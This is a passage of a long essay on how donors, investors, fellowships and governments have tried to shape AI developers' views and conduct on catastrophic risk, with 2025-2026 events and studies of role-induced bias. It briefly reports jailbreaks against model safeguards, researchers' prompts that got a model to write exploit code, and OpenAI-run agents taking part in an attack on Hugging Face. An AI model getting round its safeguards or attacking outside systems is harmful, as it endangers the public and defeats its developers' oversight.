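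The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but they used it badly. Ilya Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the board gave staff and investors almost no explanation. A commenter on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* blames that silence for the directors' loss of legitimacy. The board's stated reason was Altman's lack of candour, so it is unclear whether the most dramatic use of the seat was an attempt to reduce catastrophic risk.

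The grant's less visible effects are harder to judge. Moskovitz has written that without it OpenAI would certainly have existed, and would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm before 2019. He recalls that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. According to one second-hand account, a researcher at the foundation thought the board seat had led to good changes, but a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. Critics reply that OpenAI was unlikely to give up a board seat for money it didn't need, so the grant may have sped up OpenAI's progress. Moskovitz says that early funders often get seats and that OpenAI would have been content with a refusal.

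Musk's experience suggests that a larger donation would not have secured more lasting influence. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, and in May 2026 a federal judge dismissed his claims that its leaders had betrayed their shared vision, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Investing in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, backed founders who were already worried about catastrophic risk. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million and valued the company at about $461 million. Moskovitz also invested. According to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, Tallinn saw the investment as a way to support safety and did not expect it to be profitable. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million.

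Critics say that these investors added a competitor to a dangerous race. In the simplest version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ and e both equal to 1, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. But every team in that model has the same motives, and the investors backed Anthropic because they expected it to be different.

Tallinn has publicly called the criticism fair but doubts that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. He argues that prominent AI founders raise money easily, so venture capitalists would have financed Anthropic instead and kept the profits that he can spend on safety.

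The funding history only partly supports him. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that no venture capital firm led a round until Spark Capital did in 2023, when several others were more interested in OpenAI. Tallinn believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early plans, so perhaps those firms would have invested in 2021 if Anthropic had asked. In that case, Tallinn's money changed only who owned the shares. But if the firms would have waited until 2023, the early investors gave Anthropic up to two more years of work. Bankman-Fried's round probably mattered more than Tallinn's, because it was nearly five times as large and came when few other investors were offering anything similar.

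Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has been very profitable. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026), an Estonian newspaper report, put his total wealth at about €15.5 billion around the time of the listing, though estimates of his Anthropic stake differ by billions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, increased its grants from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn says about half his giving doesn't appear in those totals. He also concedes that his plan works badly if catastrophe comes soon, because he can't give away shares he hasn't been able to sell.

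Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour, a risk investors face as much as employees do.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky argues for having a safety-minded company at the frontier. He says it can develop cheap precautions for others to copy, try out policies that governments might later require, and collect evidence about what advanced AI can do. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and his wife owns a significant amount of its equity. When readers raised this conflict of interest, he replied that he hadn't meant to suggest it had no effect on his views.

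Events in 2026 support part of his case. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, so at least one precaution has spread to a rival. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and its early backers evidently could not prevent that, even if they wanted to. The backers' defence is stronger against the claim that they brought Anthropic into existence than against the claim that they helped it catch up sooner.

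### Fellowships, courses and prizes

Other donors pay to train people. MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley, matches participants with experienced AI safety researchers for about three months. In 2025 its co-director Ryan Kidd looked up 292 people who had finished before that year and found current information for 242. About 80 per cent were working on AI safety and about 10 per cent on making AI more capable.

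Frontier companies run similar programmes. For groups starting in 2026, the Anthropic Fellows Program offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing power. That comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow before the cost of supervisors. Anthropic said that more than 40 per cent of its first group later joined the company full time, so the programme also recruits staff. It may raise the average level of concern among Anthropic's staff by bringing in people who are already concerned, rather than by persuading existing staff, but it also adds talented people to a company that is competing to build more capable AI.

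Placement figures can make a programme look more effective than it is. Suppose that 80 of 100 graduates do safety work, but so do 60 of the 100 best rejected applicants. If the two groups were equally able and motivated, the programme added only 20 safety researchers. At $125,000 a place, each additional researcher cost $625,000, four times the $156,000 spent per graduate doing safety work. Even those 20 may have been worried about catastrophic risk before they applied, in which case the training gave them skills and contacts but didn't change their views.

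Courses reach more people for less money. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, has taught thousands of people about AI safety through free online courses. Its students choose to enrol, so an end-of-course survey would have the same problem as the survey of people who chose to attend the Harvard event.

Funders have offered prizes for both research ideas and persuasive arguments. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, paid $274,000 for proposals on how to get AI systems to report what they know. It received 197 proposals, and entrants didn't have to be worried about AI to win. A separate competition that year offered $20,000 for short arguments that would convince machine-learning researchers, executives and policymakers of the danger from AI. Its judges could reward arguments that sounded convincing, but AI Impacts later found in polls that such arguments don't always change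 people's estimates of the risk.

Researchers who accept the arguments may still not want to change fields. In a comment on *Reshaping the AI Industry* (Ruthenis, 2022), John Schulman, then at OpenAI, wrote that the machine-learning community undervalued practical alignment methods, even leaving catastrophic risk aside. He blamed poor marketing, a lack of standard tests and data, the need for human participants and the cost of computing power. Another commenter pointed out that doctoral students need publishable results within a year or two and can't risk a subject that may not produce any. Donors can address these problems by paying for data, computing power and projects short enough to finish, without having to change anyone's estimate of the danger.

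### The money pulling the other way

In 2025 Meta began offering AI researchers pay comparable to that of sports stars. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down Meta's offer of about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. That is more than eight times what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI.

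By the autumn of 2026, even those offers looked modest next to the value of Anthropic shares. The venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock after its first week of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The company's seven co-founders were worth about $20 billion each (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*).

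| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| FLI's research grants, 2015 | about $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million |
| Anthropic's first funding round, 2021 | $124 million |
| Deitke's reported package at Meta, 2025 | $250 million |
| Menlo Ventures' stake in Anthropic, 2026 | about $25 billion |
| Anthropic staff's options and awards at the offering price, 2026 | $232.5 billion |

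Grants and equity stakes are not directly comparable, because a grant is money spent and a stake can lose half its value in a month, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters here. With $100 million, a donor could replace the average equity of two Anthropic employees, or buy about 1/15,000 of the company. No foundation of ordinary size can offer enough money to outweigh the incentives to keep building.

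Anthropic's own shareholders might come closer. KSL values the founders' promised gifts at $112 billion and reports that the company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the founders gave 1 per cent of their promised gifts to AI safety, that would be about 37 times the OpenAI grant. But much of the money for studying AI's dangers would then come from people who got rich by building AI.

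### The charge of capture

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was shaping the rules to suit itself by frightening state legislators into passing laws that would burden its smaller competitors. Other critics have focused on the donors. In 2023 Politico reported that a network financed by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies, and that critics thought the network was steering attention towards distant dangers and away from present harms.

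Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California safety law whose main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a law would do little to harm start-ups, though it could still hurt a large rival. Critics gained further grounds for suspicion in February 2026, when Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation.

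The funders' relationships are a better reason for suspicion than Sacks's claim about start-ups. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review applications for the 2015 grants. When the foundation paid for its OpenAI seat, Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed all of this at the time. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Karnofsky about AI risk, has also told its audience that Open Philanthropy is its largest funder. People in such a small circle may still be slow to notice mistakes they share, even when they are honest about their connections.

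Concern about catastrophic risk is common among people donors don't pay, which suggests that donors didn't buy it. Most of the researchers in Grace's surveys presumably never received money from a safety funder, yet in 2024 half of them put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton became much more worried while Google was paying him. Grace's project, AI Impacts, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, but critics can check its questions and methods.

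Open Philanthropy has also funded criticism of its own views. In 2023 it awarded $225,000 to essays on AI risk, including one that argued that an advanced AI is less than 1 per cent likely to deceive its developers about its goals by default. Political money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Investors and executives, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a group that opposes many state AI laws.

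Capture most plausibly explains what researchers choose to study. If most grants are for work on catastrophic risk, a young researcher who doubts the risk may study it anyway and keep quiet about those doubts. The field could then produce careful work and still lead outsiders to overestimate how many researchers agree.

### When funding makes a message less credible

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how a trial's funding affects doctors' trust in it. They gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying the quality of each trial and who had paid for it. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the government had. Company funding reduced trust in well-designed trials as much as in poor ones. Good safety research could likewise lose readers who distrust its funder.

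Disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people advise others on the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more when the people they advised guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more after revealing how they were paid, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the added exaggeration.

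People are more likely to believe speakers who have something to lose by speaking. Elaine Walster and colleagues found in 1966 that even a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. Jacob Coxon's warning was more believable because he had just forfeited his Anthropic shares. A similar warning from a campaign financed by Anthropic's founders would be less believable, especially if it supported rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals.

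The funder matters less when developers can check a claim for themselves. An engineer who can rerun an experiment doesn't need to trust whoever paid for it, but a reader of an essay about superintelligence has to rely almost entirely on trust. Hiding the sponsor would be the worst choice, because it would be manipulative and anyone who found out later would have good reason to doubt the rest of the funder's work.

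### What $100 million could test

A donor with $100 million could find out which of these routes works before spending much on any of them. To measure how much fellowships achieve, the donor could find 400 applicants who are just good enough for one and choose 200 of them at random. At $125,000 each, the places would cost $25 million. The trial could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points between the two groups in the share of people doing safety work two years later. If 64 per cent of the fellows and 50 per cent of the others were doing safety work by then, the fellowships would have produced 28 additional safety researchers at about $900,000 each. Some donors might then prefer to pay experienced engineers to move into safety research.

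The trial of conversations and job offers proposed earlier would show whether those engineers need arguments, money or both. With 1,200 participants, the conversations would cost about $1.2 million at Arkose's rate. Offering half the participants three months of safety work at $50,000 each would add $30 million if they all accepted. Most would probably decline, so the real cost could be closer to $10 million.

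About $15 million could pay for demonstrations. The interviews and reading studies suggest that researchers prefer evidence from current systems to theory, but they don't suggest that this evidence changes researchers' minds. Sceptical engineers could write down in advance which results would raise their estimate of the risk and by how much. The organisers would then give a random half of them the results and the means to repeat the experiment, while the others read a good essay on the same subject. Sceptics should help design the experiments, and the donor should promise to publish reassuring results.

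Staff at frontier companies are harder to reach, and a donor can't compensate them for lost shares. But it could pay an outside body a few million dollars to survey them confidentially and work out how to verify signatures on a conditional pledge. Another $20 million could guarantee $500,000 each to 40 people who lose their jobs after raising a safety concern through proper channels. Independent lawyers would have to decide who qualified, regardless of whether the donor agreed with the concern. This guarantee would matter most to employees with few vested shares. The donor could compare how many of them raised concerns before and after the guarantee began, to get a rough idea of whether fear of dismissal had kept them quiet.

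If every engineer accepted the offer of safety work, these projects would cost about $95 million. If only one in five accepted, the donor would have roughly $30 million left to expand whichever project had changed the most people's work. The donor should not spend any of that money on another board seat unless the company first agrees in writing on what it must tell directors, and lets them report publicly on what they have achieved in the seat.

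## What governments have tried

Governments can offer developers money or advice, as donors can, but they can also order a company to withdraw a model. They began with persuasion and voluntary promises, and in 2026 the United States and the European Union also began to compel developers.

### Summits and state evaluators

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. The week before the summit, OpenAI announced a team to study catastrophic risks, and the month after the summit it published its Preparedness Framework.

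That framework was one reason for OpenAI's training pause in August 2026, so the summit may have had a large effect nearly three years later. But Anthropic had published a similar policy six weeks before the summit, and OpenAI might have written its own without a British deadline. The summit probably did little to change the views of the leading companies' chief executives, since they had already acknowledged the risk of extinction in May 2023.

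Companies at Bletchley also agreed that governments should test their models before release, but nothing required them to allow it. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute early access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early access later that year. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, works with an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

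These evaluators' clearest documented effects on products have been changes to safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a third technique could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways to get around its protections against biological misuse, and some led to new engineering work. Anthropic said the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of one British finding.

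Neither company said that a finding had delayed or cancelled a release. In December 2025 the British institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These techniques defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. Companies had released those systems anyway. Evaluators seem to persuade engineers when they can show them a specific fault that is easy to fix. Nobody has published evidence that evaluators' findings changed a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk.

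### Voluntary promises

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. They promised to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report on what their systems can do. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had security measures that it kept secret for good reasons, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had fulfilled its promise.

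At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. By 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR counted 12 companies with published policies on such risks. Companies give up little by publishing a policy. Anthropic, one of the signatories, later dropped its promise to pause even if other developers didn't.

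President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, especially for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for unintended access to other computer systems
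- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duties. It also sets no single test method and no common auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down, and an auditor who found that a model was too dangerous to train could only tell the board.

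Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted outside review two weeks earlier, when both promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the accord may have been a bigger change for the other four. An interagency Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced in October, gives the promises some political weight. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

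On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and set minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is weaker, saying only that the companies "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord had therefore produced no published audit by early December. The most useful early sign will be whether any auditor may publish its findings without the company's consent.

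### The American restrictions of June 2026

The Trump administration took on what Axios called an unprecedented role as gatekeeper because Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Ten days later, his administration stopped relying on voluntary cooperation.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for the general public. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of this and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic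 couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The models had already gone through testing with the US government and the British institute, according to TestingCatalog's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after export order*. Anthropic complied but called the order a "misunderstanding", according to The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. The company still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

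The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's other models had stayed on sale, so the company lost only part of its revenue. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier, staff to help test them, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, so they can't all be attributed to the order.

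The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had judged the model's abilities similar to those that prompted the Anthropic order, and that OpenAI "was forced" to delay the full rollout and split access into tiers. Both descriptions may be fair, since a request is hard to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's best model. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

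These are the strongest cases of a government changing a release, but the changes affected only who could use the finished models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 5 per cent of the OpenAI agents involved in July's attack on Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on an unreleased research model. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so limits on customers couldn't have prevented the attack. A government worried about loss of control would also need authority over training and internal use.

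### European and state law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

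A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's legal duties still apply to Meta.

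The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market, and warning that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

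Employees could help check those declarations. They can now report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox at the AI Office. This lowers C, the cost of acting in the decision rule, for someone who fears dismissal. Someone on a small team might still be easy to identify from what she reports.

American states have imposed much smaller penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $3 million about every 23 minutes. Such a law is more likely to work through publicity, or through lawsuits that use the published framework against a company that ignored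 it, than through fines.

### Whether a fine outweighs a delay

Whether the EU's much larger fine gives a company reason to delay a release depends on what the delay would cost. Suppose a company earns $5.8 billion a month, roughly Anthropic's average in the third quarter, and its next model would raise that by a fifth, or $1.16 billion a month. The EU requires safety work that would delay the release. The company can skip the work and risk the maximum fine, or do it and permanently lose all the extra sales to rivals. Suppose also that the company cares only about money. The calculation leaves out the cost of serving customers.

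The fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so for a fast-growing company it is a smaller share of current turnover. The first row below assumes the previous year's turnover matched the current rate, and the second assumes it was a third of that.

| Previous year's turnover | Maximum fine | Delay that costs the same as a certain fine | Delay that costs the same as a 10% chance of the fine |
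|---|---|---|---|
| $69.6bn | $2.1bn | 55 days | 5 days |
| $23.2bn | $0.7bn | 18 days | 2 days |

A company in the second row that saw a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine would rather risk the fine than wait more than two days. The calculation assumes that every delayed sale is lost, but some customers would buy later. If only half the extra sales were lost, each delay in the table would double.

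An order to leave the market could hurt a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues this about the Act in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. If the company in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it $1.16 billion a month. The loss would exceed the smaller fine within three weeks and continue until the company complied.

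How likely a penalty is depends partly on politics. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission fears new tariffs, it may ask a company more questions instead of fining it, and companies can take that into account.

### Governments that want to go faster

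The administration that shut down Fable 5 also wants American companies to build advanced AI first. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that clearing the model would strengthen "America's leadership in AI". In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause outright, Axios reported. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

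This is the argument companies make about careless rivals, applied to countries. It is a reasonable objection to an American pause that China doesn't join, but it doesn't show that China would refuse a joint pause that each side could verify. It also depends on the view that losing the race is worse than almost anything else. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team cuts safety when teams are this strongly opposed to a rival winning.

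National security specialists appear less certain that a lead is worth any risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), they included former under secretaries, retired generals and people still serving in government. The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050, and what chance of catastrophe would be too high to keep pushing for American leadership in AI.

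The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of respondents expected a level of risk at or above the limit they had set. Only 40 per cent put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent or more. If both questions referred to the same catastrophe, at least 21 per cent of respondents had a limit below 5 per cent, which is low for people who work on competition between states.

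The 61 per cent figure includes people whose estimate equalled their limit. Because people favour round numbers, some may have answered 5 per cent to both questions, and they would count even if they were content to continue. The respondents were not a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. But the survey closed before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, so a later one might have found more concern.

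Setting a limit in a questionnaire also shows only what respondents say they are willing to do. The institute observed that strong anonymous support for mandatory regulation had not led to broad public calls for it. Officials may keep quiet for the same reasons as engineers. Several respondents also complained that government depends on the industry for expertise and has little ability to evaluate AI on its own. This makes it harder both to persuade companies and to compel them, because an official who can't check a company's claims can't correct its mistakes or prove a violation.

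### How competition law deters a joint pause

Governments can also discourage restraint by accident. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. If a court decided that a joint pause was such an agreement, Lawfare explains, the pause would be illegal whether or not it made anyone safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from engineers, who had argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A company that pauses alone does not break this rule, so the law most strongly discourages joint restraint, which is the kind the racing models support.

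Companies have said for years that antitrust risk discourages them from working together. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Those lawyers have had little official guidance. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, found that regulators had not replaced them.

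The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, because new rules could keep smaller competitors out.

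They may be talking about different kinds of agreement. Current and former officials say that existing law permits genuine cooperation on safety. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, so warning a rival about a jailbreak is probably legally safe. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would need.

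Competition law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it is also a convenient excuse for executives who don't want one. They could show which it is by using an existing procedure to ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a specific agreement. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Even if the department said it would not sue, customers and competitors still could. Congress could reduce the legal risk further by ordering every frontier company to wait, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

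### Whether law changes beliefs

Anthropic changed Fable 5 within three weeks but maintained that the reported weakness was minor. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 while objecting to the process. The government changed both companies' behavior but, as far as anyone can tell, not their beliefs about the danger.

A developer's beliefs may not matter much for a product release. A regulator can see whether a model is on sale, and customers can't misuse a withdrawn model, whatever the company thinks of the order. Beliefs matter more for decisions that regulators can't easily see, such as which experiments to run or whether to investigate an odd result. Someone who fears catastrophe will look for dangers that no rule covers, while someone who doesn't may answer only the regulator's questions. Developers who take precautions only because a law requires them may also stop when the law ends.

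Forcing developers to act could still change their beliefs over time. If all companies have to delay dangerous models, their staff gain less by persuading themselves that the danger is imaginary. Compulsory risk assessments may also make engineers examine evidence they would otherwise have ignored. But an order they consider technically mistaken could make them trust the next warning less. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report suggests that its staff had reason to feel that way.

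The AI Act could be used to test whether regulation changes developers' views. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations carries systemic risk, and it places extra duties on the developer. Each year, researchers could ask engineers at companies just above and just below that threshold the same questions about catastrophe. If concern rose only at the companies with extra duties, and the same individuals had changed their answers, the law would probably have changed some minds. If those companies' conduct improved but their engineers' answers stayed the same, regulators would know that they have to keep checking.

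## Evidence from other professions

If employees at frontier companies worry less about catastrophe than outsiders do, the work may have changed their minds, or it may have attracted people who were already less worried. Experiments with debaters and law students can separate these explanations because participants, unlike those employees, were assigned their positions at random.

### Arguing for an assigned side

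At international debating tournaments, organisers randomly assign teams to speak for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely it was that statements that would help one side were true. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone.

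The two sides had the same average beliefs when the tournaments began. After the 15 minutes, debaters who were to speak for a motion rated the factual claims that favoured it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams on their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not reliably shrink either gap. At the two tournaments where the researchers checked again the next day, about 80 per cent of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained.

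Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about half as large among more experienced debaters, but their confidence was just as biased. When debaters were asked to divide money between a neutral charity and one linked to the motion, they hardly favoured their own side before the debate and favoured it only slightly afterwards. Arguing a position may therefore change what people think is true more easily than what they care about.

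Money had little to do with this, since the debaters lost a little money by being wrong. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the debaters had collected more arguments for their own side and apparently had not allowed for the imbalance. A developer who spends years answering objections to her company's plans could do the same. Taking away her shares would not correct the resulting bias, and testing whether her view changes when the profit changes would not detect it.

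Lawyers show the same bias. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied students who argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court as a classroom exercise. More than half of the students randomly assigned to the government's side predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to the defendant's. Most had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect.

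The bias might grow over the years someone spends at an AI company, but there is little evidence that it does. Students who had their roles for five days were no more biased than those who had them for half an hour, although the two groups took the course in different semesters and read different materials. The effect in the debates was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. A 7-point gap between two sides means that each moved about 3.5 points from neutral. If a job lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe given by the researcher in the earlier example from 10 to 6.5 per cent, the benefit of leaving would fall from $100,000 to $65,000. Both amounts are far below the $2 million that leaving would cost her.

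A campaigner or safety researcher who spends every day collecting reasons to worry would presumably drift towards higher estimates of AI risk, for the same reason that a product manager drifts towards lower ones.

### Bargaining over the same evidence

Biased judgement can also prevent agreements that would benefit both sides. In the main experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed from their own work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, two people played the parties to a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with the plaintiff claiming $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that they had. Each guessed what a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, then tried to settle within 30 minutes while legal fees mounted. On average, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants', and pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

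*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes for students a version of the experiment that varied when people learned their role. Those who knew it before reading the evidence settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication that again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first, but the effect was so much smaller that one of the statistical analyses favoured no effect.

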